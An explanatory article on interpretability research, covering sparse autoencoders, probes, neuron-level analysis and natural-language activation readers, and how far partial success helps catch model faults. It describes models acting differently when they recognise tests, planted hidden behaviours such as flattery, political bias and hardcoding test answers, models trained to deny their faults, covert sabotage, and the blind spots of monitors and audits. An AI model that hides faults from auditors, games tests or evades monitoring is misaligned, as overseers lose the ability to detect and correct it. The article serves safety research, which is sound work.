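# Partially successful interpretability tools: does catching some of a model's faults make it safer?

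## What interpretability tools read, and what partial success means

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network gets from its input to its output. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, consists of billions of numbers. An automatic training process gradually adjusts them until the model writes useful text. Programmers don't choose the numbers, so they can't look up why the model gave one answer and not another. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei compares training to growing a plant, because developers set the conditions but the resulting structure is hard to predict or explain.

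Safety researchers worry that a model could pick up a fault in training, meaning a dangerous or unwanted disposition such as a hidden goal, that its behaviour would not reveal. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes before answering. They are especially weak against deception, because a deceptive model can produce outputs that hide the fault. White-box methods inspect the model's internal computation. They already catch some things, but they recover only part of what is inside a model. It is hard to say how much that part helps with safety, because "partly works" can mean several different things.

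### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, typically thousands of them. This list is called an activation, and all the tools below take activations as input.

Researchers mostly assume that an activation is a mixture of features, patterns that each stand for one concept the model uses. A neuron is the unit that contributes one number to the activation. Looking for concepts in single neurons worked fairly well in image models. Amodei recalls a "car detector" neuron that responded when wheel detectors in a lower layer fired. In language models, though, most neurons responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model can store more concepts than it has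 neurons because concepts share neurons.

In a toy example, two neurons can represent three concepts if each concept has its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for carrots, (−0.5, 0.87) for Russia and (−0.5, −0.87) for guilt. When only one concept is present, the two neurons' values together identify it. The first neuron's value alone can't distinguish Russia from guilt, because it is −0.5 for both. When carrots and Russia are present together, the values add to (0.5, 0.87), and each of the two concepts registers at only half strength along its own direction. So concepts interfere little with each other when few are present at once, but more when many are.

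Superposition is still the working assumption in much of the field. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), for example, starts from it. But Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that researchers misread the classic evidence for it. From preliminary audits of one open model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. If that holds up, researchers could study neurons directly and skip some of the methods described next.

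### Sparse autoencoders, probes and natural-language readers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features:

$$h \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n$$

Here $h$ is the activation, each $d$ is a direction in the dictionary, and each $f$ measures how strongly that direction is present. Training pushes the sum to match $h$ while keeping nearly all the $f$ values at zero. The resulting directions have no names, so a person or another AI model reads the passages in which each direction is most active and writes a label for it.

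*White-Box Interpretability*, a set of third-party notes on an Anthropic system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model), reports that an SAE feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active as the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. The label describes the texts that activate the feature and does not establish that the model felt anything. A reviewer can still use it to choose which of many thousands of transcripts to open.

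Features can also be turned up or down, which gives some evidence that they do real work in the model. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and the model got every one right. Then they added a statement to each question suggesting that the user meant harm. Accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what a coin would score. The researchers traced the drop to a single feature associated with refusal, which was steering the model's attention away from the correct answer. When they damped that one feature, accuracy went back up to 93%. (Their dictionary came from a crosscoder, a close relative of the SAE.)

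SAEs are hard to use day to day because they produce so much output. Der, Kamath and Thompson, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), note that even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or the particular word being processed. They tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the SAE. In one example, a model wrongly answers that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. An ordinary SAE's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged version surfaced features for wrong answers to number puzzles.

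A probe is a much simpler tool, a small classifier that flags one chosen property, such as deception. Researchers collect activations $h$ from examples with the property and examples without it, then fit a set of weights $w$ so that the score $w \cdot h$ is high for the first group and low for the second. The simplest method sets $w$ to the difference between the two groups' average activations.

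Anthropic's researchers used that recipe on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored a suspicious 0% for misbehaviour on the company's alignment tests. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who heads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how they compared activations on prompts like "you're in a test" with activations on prompts like "you are talking to a real user". The difference is a direction for test-awareness, and scoring new activations along it gives a probe. The researchers also subtracted the direction while the model worked, a technique they call steering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the misbehaviour rate then rose to roughly 8%, which shows that the earlier 0% had depended on the model recognising tests.

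Researchers can only train a probe for a property they have already thought of. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found them "pretty great" for suggesting explanations that nobody had expected. But SAEs did worse than probes and steering when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

The newest of these tools is the natural-language reader, a language model that learns to describe another model's activations in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built one at Anthropic, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can mark a description right or wrong. The researchers therefore used two copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes a description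 of it. The second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction.

The quality score runs from 0, for always guessing the average activation, to 1, for a perfect reconstruction. Before the main training, both copies of the model are trained on summaries that Claude wrote, which brings the score to about 0.3 or 0.4. The main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

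Their most instructive case is a bug in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another foreign language. The reader repeatedly described the user as really a native Russian speaker, well before any Russian appeared in the output. One Russian reply came after a message that mentioned vodka, so the researchers changed the drink to champagne, and the model still answered in Russian. The descriptions led them to the cause, malformed training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

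The training score doesn't require descriptions to be true, however, and some are false. One of the reader's descriptions quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that mentions no jacket. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that such inventions usually get the theme right and the specifics wrong, and that a claim is more reliable when it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. It is easy to check a description against the text, but hard to check claims about the model's reasoning, which are the ones safety researchers care about.

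### Audits and monitoring

Developers use these tools to audit models and to monitor them. In an audit, auditors search a whole model before release. They can spend days on it, and they often do not know what they are looking for. In monitoring, developers run checks that need little compute on every conversation, or a large share of them, while people use the model. Some developers run similar checks during training.

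Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the company has used its tool in audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but that the tool is impractical for large-scale monitoring because it writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. Writing 300 tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model takes about 60 trillion arithmetic operations, while running a probe on an activation of 8,000 numbers takes about 16,000. So a tool can do well in an audit and still require too much computation to run in deployment. A good monitor, meanwhile, may be useless for finding a fault that nobody has thought of.

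### Four fractions that pass for partial success

When someone says that a tool "finds some of what is there", the sentence could refer to any of four numbers.

One measure of partial success is feature coverage, the share of a model's features that a tool has found. Coverage can be counted by kind (distinct concepts) or by occurrence (how often a known feature accounts for what is active). A dictionary of common concepts can score well by occurrence while missing most of the rare ones. Amodei's figures, 30 million features found in a model that may hold a billion or more, are counts by kind.

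Coverage of features is different from coverage of faults. A tool may detect some kinds of fault but have blind spots for others, which it will miss no matter how many times it is run.

The detection rate is the share of real faults or incidents that a tool flags. It needs to be reported with the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that the tool flags, because a tool that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a tool that checks a million harmless conversations flags 10,000 of them for review.

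What people ultimately want to know is the share of expected harm that the tool averts. For each kind of fault $k$, let $n_k$ be the number of incidents in a year, $c_k$ the harm per incident, $r_k$ the detection rate, and $a_k$ the share of flagged incidents in which somebody acts in time to prevent the harm. Then:

$$\text{share of harm averted} = \frac{\sum_k n_k \, c_k \, r_k \, a_k}{\sum_k n_k \, c_k}$$

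These four numbers can come apart badly. Imagine an SAE-based monitor that has found 10% of a model's features. The model has three kinds of fault, with harm in arbitrary units:

| Kind of fault | Incidents a year | Harm per incident | Detection rate | Total harm | Harm in flagged incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on coding tasks | 900 | 1 | 90% | 900 | 810 |
| Leaking private data | 90 | 10 | 50% | 900 | 450 |
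| Covert sabotage | 10 | 1,000 | 0% | 10,000 | 0 |

The monitor detects two of the three kinds of fault. It flags 855 of the 1,000 incidents (85.5%), but those incidents account for only 1,260 of the 11,800 units of harm, or about 11%. If staff prevent the harm in half of the flagged cases, total harm falls by about 5%.

Suppose the tool is instead a single probe for sabotage that catches eight of the ten sabotage incidents and nothing else. Its feature coverage is practically zero, and it flags 0.8% of all incidents, but with the same staff it averts about 34% of the harm. The example deliberately makes the rarest fault by far the worst. Many safety researchers think the real situation is similar, so a detection rate averaged over common incidents does not reassure them much.

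### Where the dispute stands

Amodei's essay describes "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". The goal is something like an MRI scan for AI that has a high probability of finding a wide range of problems. Amodei would bet strongly on reaching it within five to ten years, but worries that very powerful systems could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. The race "is not an all-or-nothing matter", because each advance makes it somewhat easier to find a model's problems. Anthropic's stated target was that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". The essay doesn't specify whether "most" counts kinds of problem, incidents or harm. The invented monitor above would miss the target if "most" counts harm, but would meet it if "most" counts kinds or incidents, as long as "reliably" is read loosely.

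Nanda was less hopeful in May 2025. He expected interpretability to be useful as one safeguard among several, but did not expect current lines of research to make any method, including interpretability, highly reliable against systems far smarter than people. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

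In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it was moving from reverse-engineering whole networks to safety problems on which researchers can measure progress with today's models. The team credits the field's successes to a "highly-incomplete but useful understanding of models". It does not rule out that reverse-engineering whole networks could work with more time, and it does not ask others to stop trying.

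A year later Anthropic's team reported a similar shift. Its long-term goal had been to decompose models fully into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside newer basic research on how models think. White-box monitoring is a high priority, partly because recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves black-box monitors with less to read. The update appeared on December 3, 2026, four weeks before Amodei's target year began.

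## Feature coverage: how much of a model's internals has been found

Anthropic's old goal of fully decomposing a model requires a way to measure progress. The natural measure is feature coverage, but nobody can compute it for a language model because nobody has a list of all its features. Researchers report other scores instead, which are easily mistaken for coverage. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, collects these scores and the cases in which they disagree.

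### What the scores count

The commonest score is variance explained. If $h$ is an activation, $\hat h$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it and $\bar h$ is the average activation, then:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Anthropic's researchers scored their natural-language reader on the same scale from 0 to 1. This score depends mostly on the parts of the activation that vary a lot, whether or not the model uses them.

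Loss recovered comes closer to measuring use. Researchers run the model, swap in $\hat h$ for $h$ at one layer, and see how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token. The loss $L$ is the size of the prediction error. To get a percentage they also need a bad case to compare with, so they "ablate" the activation, which means overwriting it with something uninformative:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

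The share of loss an SAE recovers depends heavily on the bad case used for comparison. Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the untouched model and 2.2 with the SAE's reconstruction. If replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss to 10, the SAE recovers 97.5% of the increase. If replacing them with their average raises it only to 4, the same SAE recovers 90%. Both conventions appear in the literature.

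Measuring the share of features found requires knowing which features a model should have, which is possible only in special cases such as board games. Karvonen and colleagues (2024), whose experiment Shi and colleagues review, used a network trained on transcripts of chess games. Such a network has to keep track of the board to predict legal moves, so the researchers knew many of the properties it should represent. For each property, they looked for a single dictionary entry that was active when the property held. The best dictionaries scored 0.48 out of 1, while linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98. The activations therefore contained the information, but the SAEs captured only about half of it in single entries. A second test let any of several precise entries signal a property, and the best score rose to 0.85, which suggests that some of the missing properties were split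 across entries.

The last score is the share of features in the dictionary, not in the whole model, that a person can understand. Usually a language model stands in for the person and uses a description of a dictionary entry to predict where that entry will be active. An SAE that had found 3% of a model's features and had good labels for 90% of them would let people understand 2.7% of the model's features.

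An SAE can also score well on this test when the directions in its dictionary are random. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) froze the directions at random values and trained only the remaining parts. Shi and colleagues report that these dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) connect results like this to a 2009 neuroscience experiment, in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. The standard analysis still found parts of its brain that predicted social emotions. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, SAEs and other methods can likewise give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

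SAE features still capture something about the trained model. The chess dictionaries scored far higher on the trained network than on one with random weights, where they scored 0.11. When researchers tried to control a known mechanism in the small language model GPT-2 by editing a few dictionary entries, a dictionary with frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained ones. But the fact that a person can understand a feature is weak evidence that the model uses it.

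A high score on one measure also doesn't guarantee a high score on another. In the board-game experiments, one SAE design beat another on loss recovered but did no better, and sometimes worse, at finding board properties. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found a more striking case. For each token in a model's vocabulary, they computed a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to write that token, now or later. They then split the activation patterns for various concepts into the part that 16 of these directions could account for and the rest. The first part held only 6 to 7% of the variance, but when they swapped it for the corresponding part of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest, which held well over 90% of the variance, had that effect in 5% of trials.

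So a reconstruction could in principle explain over 90% of the variance and miss most of what influenced the output. It is not known whether ordinary SAEs miss that part. The result also comes from one kind of task on Anthropic's own models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication.

### Dark matter

The part of the activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct, $h - \hat h$, goes by the name of dark matter. The term sounds like a single quantity, but Shi and colleagues found published figures for at least three different ones:

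| Model and method | What the figure counts | Accounted for | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, SAEs | Variance in a middle layer's activations | At least 65% | At most 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAEs | Variance in one layer's activations, extrapolated to an unlimited dictionary | About 81% | About 19% |
| An 18-layer model, cross-layer transcoder | Paths from input to output, weighted by strength | 61% | 39% |
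| Claude 3.5 Haiku, attribution graphs | Prompts for which researchers found the explanation satisfying | About 25% | About 75% |

The third row involves a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce a layer's computation as well as its activations. Researchers can use it to trace how the input influences the output through a chain of features. Wherever the transcoder's reconstruction is off, they add an "error node" to hold the difference. The 61% is the share of influence that travels from input to output without passing through an error node. The last row reports the researchers' own judgement of whether the resulting graph, a diagram of which features drove which, gave them any satisfying insight into how the model answered.

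The figures in these rows cannot be converted into one another. An SAE leaving 35% of the variance unexplained does not mean that 35% of the model's behaviour is unexplained, and the 61% in the third row cannot be used to predict how many prompts will make sense to a person.

Joshua Engels and colleagues made the best-known attempt to find out what dark matter consists of in 2024. They used linear regression to try to predict the leftovers from SAEs on Google's open Gemma 2 models from the original activations, which would have been impossible if the leftovers were pure noise. They could predict the size of the leftover well, with an $R^2$ between 0.70 and 0.95 (1 is perfect), and the leftover itself less well, between 0.15 and 0.72. They also found that large SAEs did badly in mostly the same contexts as small ones. This last finding should worry safety researchers, because it means a bigger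 SAE doesn't provide an independent check for whatever the smaller one missed.

Some dark matter may consist of undiscovered features, as it was natural to assume at the time, but its predictability alone can't show that. An SAE that made every reconstruction 10% too small would leave a perfectly predictable error containing no new concept, and common training methods do shrink reconstructions somewhat.

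Later work also suggests that SAEs represent some concepts poorly because of their geometry. Gurnee and colleagues found that a model represents its character count along a curve in its activations. An SAE's dictionary contains only straight directions, so it needs many of them to approximate one curve, and the approximation can leave an error. Part of the activation may also be dense, with no sparse description. The 19% that Engels and colleagues' fit leaves unexplained, however large the dictionary, is an extrapolation about one family of SAEs, and another method might not have the same limit.

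### Thirty million features out of a billion

The best-known estimate of feature coverage is still Amodei's, which is that 30 million features have been found in Claude 3 Sonnet out of perhaps a billion or more. That is about 3%, but the billion is a guess, and the 30 million may count some features more than once because SAEs often split a feature over several dictionary entries. In GPT-2, researchers found one simple fact about word position spread over at least ten entries.

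SAEs on the same model explained at least 65% of the variance (first row of the table), which seems high if only 3% of features have been found. The two figures could both be right if the features found so far are mostly the common ones.

To see how much difference this can make, rank a model's billion features from the commonest to the rarest. Assume that the feature of rank $k$ occurs in proportion to $1/k$, which is roughly how word frequencies behave in English, and that SAEs find the commonest features first. The 30 million commonest features then account for this share of all occurrences:

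$$\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{3 \times 10^7} 1/k}{\sum_{k=1}^{10^9} 1/k} \approx \frac{\ln(3 \times 10^7) + 0.577}{\ln(10^9) + 0.577} = \frac{17.79}{21.30} \approx 84\%$$

The same dictionary would have 3% coverage by kind and 84% by occurrence.

The $1/k$ law is an assumption, and the answer is very sensitive to it. If occurrences fall off as $1/k^{0.8}$, the share covered drops to 49%, and with $1/\sqrt{k}$ it drops to 17%. With $1/k^{1.2}$ it rises to almost 99%. The estimate also assumes that SAEs find the most frequent features first. This has some support, since SAEs recover frequent features better than rare ones in experiments on synthetic data. If SAEs found features in random order, finding 3% of them would cover about 3% of occurrences.

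Under the $1/k$ law, the feature of rank 30 million, which marks the line between found and missed features, makes up one in every 640 million feature occurrences. If we also assume that about 100 features are active on each token, it appears once in 6.4 million tokens, or about fifty novels' worth of text. Deception in general is far more common than that and surely falls among the found features. A model's own intention to mislead the people who check its work is a much narrower concept. It could easily be rarer than that in ordinary text, in which case it would fall among the missed features.

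The concept of deceiving an overseer might come up much more often in transcripts of AI agents working under supervision, and training SAEs on such transcripts could make it easier to find. Alternatively, the model may have no separate feature for this concept and may instead combine "deceive" with "overseer", which are both common. A dictionary of common features would then be enough to reveal it, provided someone noticed the combination.

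An SAE can find a concept and still miss some of its occurrences. Chanin and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied a dictionary entry for words beginning with S in the small open model Gemma-2-2B. The entry generally worked well but did not activate on the word "short". A separate entry for "short" activated instead and also encoded the first letter. SAE training encourages this because it favors low total activity, and one active entry uses less than two. In tests on first letters, this effect, called "absorption", affected up to about 35% of cases on average, depending on the dictionary. If the same thing happens with deception, a reviewer who watches the general deception entry could miss a type of deception that has its own entry.

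### Are neurons readable already?

All of this assumes that a model's concepts are hidden in superposition and have to be extracted. Cammarata's essay disputes this. If neurons are the natural parts of a network, the coverage problem becomes much easier, because we can count the neurons and so know the total.

The classic evidence against treating individual neurons as units of meaning came from Inception v1, an early image-recognition model, in which one neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an October 2026 article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. He argues that most neurons that seem muddled started with one meaning and branched out to related ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do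 it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the end result might think the network had packed unrelated things together.

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project that he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. Models and tools have both improved since then, but the two numbers come from different tests. He warns that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing", and he treats it as a rough indication.

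Others have gone back to neurons too. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons give as sparse a description of a model as SAE features do. In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. From a description, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, when the alternative was random text. Most of the neurons had a single dominant function, though Tigges and colleagues concede that some mix unrelated ones.

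Later that month, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, came to a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying what each neuron contributes to the output. Earlier work had mostly studied what makes a neuron active. One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Single facts were still spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for things related to the fact, so a researcher could interpret them.

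The critics mostly object to what people have concluded from the essay. According to *Media Monitor*'s account of their views, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier, while Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field, since researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

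The November papers partly answer the charge that the essay was a hunch, but they have drawn objections of their own. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's pruning test to 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more in total, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. Goodfire had also left one always-active block of the network out of its test. With that block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. These results challenge the claimed sparsity of the networks but not the 90% figure, which inneratom-ai plans to test next.

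Another objection, made by testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, is that a theory of what neurons do has to hold up on unfamiliar input. testingthewaters asks for tests on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn on the spot, and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). This seems the most important of the objections for safety, because a label that fits a neuron's behaviour on ordinary web text may not fit it during an attack or an attempt at sabotage.

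### How 90% and 0.01% can both be right

Cammarata and Hilton measure different things. Cammarata's number is about the narrower task of labelling parts. Even for that task, *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, distinguishes several tests that researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning. The tests check whether the unit responds to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays one causal role, or resists division into smaller parts. A unit can pass some of these tests and fail others. The "John" neuron, for example, appears to have mixed meanings when judged by its inputs but a single clear meaning when judged by its output.

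Hilton's 0.01% refers to a model's inner workings, which have no agreed unit, so it is best read as a rough judgement that the explained part is tiny. To explain a behaviour, researchers have to know how the parts act together and why they produce one answer rather than another.

A toy calculation shows how quickly the two can diverge. Suppose a behaviour depends on $n$ neurons, each has a 90% chance of having a correct label, independently of the others, and researchers need every label to explain the behaviour. The chance that all the labels are correct is $0.9^n$, which is 35% for 10 neurons, about 0.5% for 50, and below 0.01% for 88. This may understate the chance of explaining the behaviour, because people can often follow a mechanism with a few labels missing, or overstate it, because a complete set of labels still leaves out how the neurons interact. The tests by inneratom-ai involved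 tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons per token, far more than 88.

Actual attempts to explain behaviour fall between the two extremes. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts Anthropic's researchers tried. But even a satisfying graph explains only part of what the model did with one prompt. It doesn't show what the model will do with the next one, which might better explain Hilton's pessimism.

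### From coverage to detection

Even if Cammarata turned out to be right about every large model, and developers had a good label for each neuron, they still wouldn't know what share of faults they could catch. To find out, they would have to choose the neurons that signal a given fault, decide how active those neurons must be to raise an alarm, and count how often the alarm goes off in faulty and in harmless cases. Harmless cases matter because a neuron for deception is presumably also active whenever a user asks for help with a detective story, which could set off a false alarm.

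*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tried the first step for harmful text. It chose neurons based on the passages that activate them, their descriptions and their effects on the output, then used them as detectors without further training. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Harmful text is also easier to detect than a hidden goal, because people can read the text and label it.

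High coverage isn't necessary for detection either. The chess probes beat the dictionaries, though each probe covered only one property. In another study that Shi and colleagues review, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in language models. Ordinary probes did better on average than probes built on SAE features, whether the training data was scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the test data. A developer who wants to know how often a tool catches faults therefore has to test it on models with known faults.

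## Detection rates: how many planted faults audits uncover

Nobody can calculate a detection rate for faults that models pick up naturally, because nobody knows how many there are. For example, an audit explained why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied unexpectedly in Russian, but we don't know how many other faults it missed, if any.

Researchers therefore plant faults. They train a model to have a particular bad habit, don't tell the auditors what it is, and count how often the auditors find it. Researchers call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. Planting faults supplies the missing total, but the resulting detection rate applies to natural faults only if they are about as easy to find as planted ones.

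### AuditBench

In an earlier experiment, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. But people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, which makes it hard to compare many tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor and gave it 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in particular situations. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another "solves" impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests.

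All 56 models started as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript training, the model learned from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, plus 3,000 ordinary ones. In document training, it learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which testers had observed the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models confessed to their planted faults when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, again in two ways. Supervised training had the models imitate answers that left out the confession. A stricter method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write.

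The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It could chat with the model under audit in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to submit ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each combination of model and configuration had 16 runs, for a total of 11,648 audits.

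Four of the tools are black-box. Prefilling forces the model to begin its reply with words the agent chooses. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message. Text completion has the model continue raw text outside the chat format. The fourth tool gives the agent transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program. Three more tools are "scaffolded" versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion, in which a helper model writes many varied prompts and gives the agent all the results.

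The remaining five tools are white-box. One is an SAE, and another is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. A third, the logit lens, translates an activation from a middle layer directly into the words it makes most likely. The last two steer the model, one towards honesty and the other towards confessing.

| Tool available to the agent | Success across all 56 models |
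|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The effect of the white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On document-trained models with supervised training against confessing, the easiest group, the five tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On transcript-trained models with the same supervised training, they changed it by less than a percentage point. On KTO-trained models, they lowered it by 3.5 points for document-trained faults and 3.8 points for transcript-trained ones.

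Even the gain of 6.7 points is modest. With 14 behaviours, always finding one that was previously never found would produce a slightly larger gain.

The best black-box result also depends heavily on how the models were trained. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two document-trained groups, and its overall average implies a rate of about 31% on the transcript-trained models. The tool has a model continue raw text, so it is well suited to finding faults the model learned from raw text. In the hardest group, transcript-trained models with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which of the four groups a real faulty model would most resemble.

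AuditBench also can't provide a false-alarm rate, because every one of its models has a planted fault. An agent that has to submit ten guesses would presumably always report a fault, even in a model that had none. Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pando* that the benchmark doesn't limit black-box questions, so an agent can often find the fault by questioning the model, which makes it hard to isolate what interpretability adds.

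### Why useful evidence often failed to help

An SAE made a large difference for one planted behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, which appears only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. On the easiest version of the model with this behaviour, the agent identified it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE. The SAE showed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared.

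Other tools did even better than the SAE on the same model. Activation oracles led to success in 14 of 16 runs, and scaffolded prefilling and text completion in 15 each. The SAE's seven extra successes alone would raise its average on this group of models by about three points. Since Sheshadri and colleagues found little benefit from SAEs on any group, SAEs can't have helped much with the other 13 behaviours.

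They call the general problem a "tool-to-agent gap", meaning that a tool can produce relevant evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer. With the model that hardcodes test results, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, though that is much easier to see once somebody has suggested hardcoding. The agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and never checked for hardcoding.

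Tools can also lead an agent away from questions that would have worked. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its effort investigating those. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. The agent also never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it, which helps explain why scaffolding made such a difference.

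These success rates therefore measure a tool and an agent together. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of scaffold may matter less as agents improve.

### Reading a hidden motive

The natural-language reader avoids one difficulty with SAEs, because it writes sentences instead of lists of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train its two halves, the describing model and the reconstructing model, together. If $\hat h(z)$ is the reconstruction of an activation $h$ from a description $z$, training pushes both halves to reduce the same error:

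$$\text{error} = \lVert h - \hat h(z) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructing model learns by ordinary regression, adjusting its weights to bring $\hat h(z)$ closer to $h$. The describing model learns by reinforcement. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. A penalty keeps its descriptions close to readable prose.

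With this setup, the two halves could develop a code that people can't read. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving, so the researchers now start from Claude's summaries. To check the later versions for hidden codes, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

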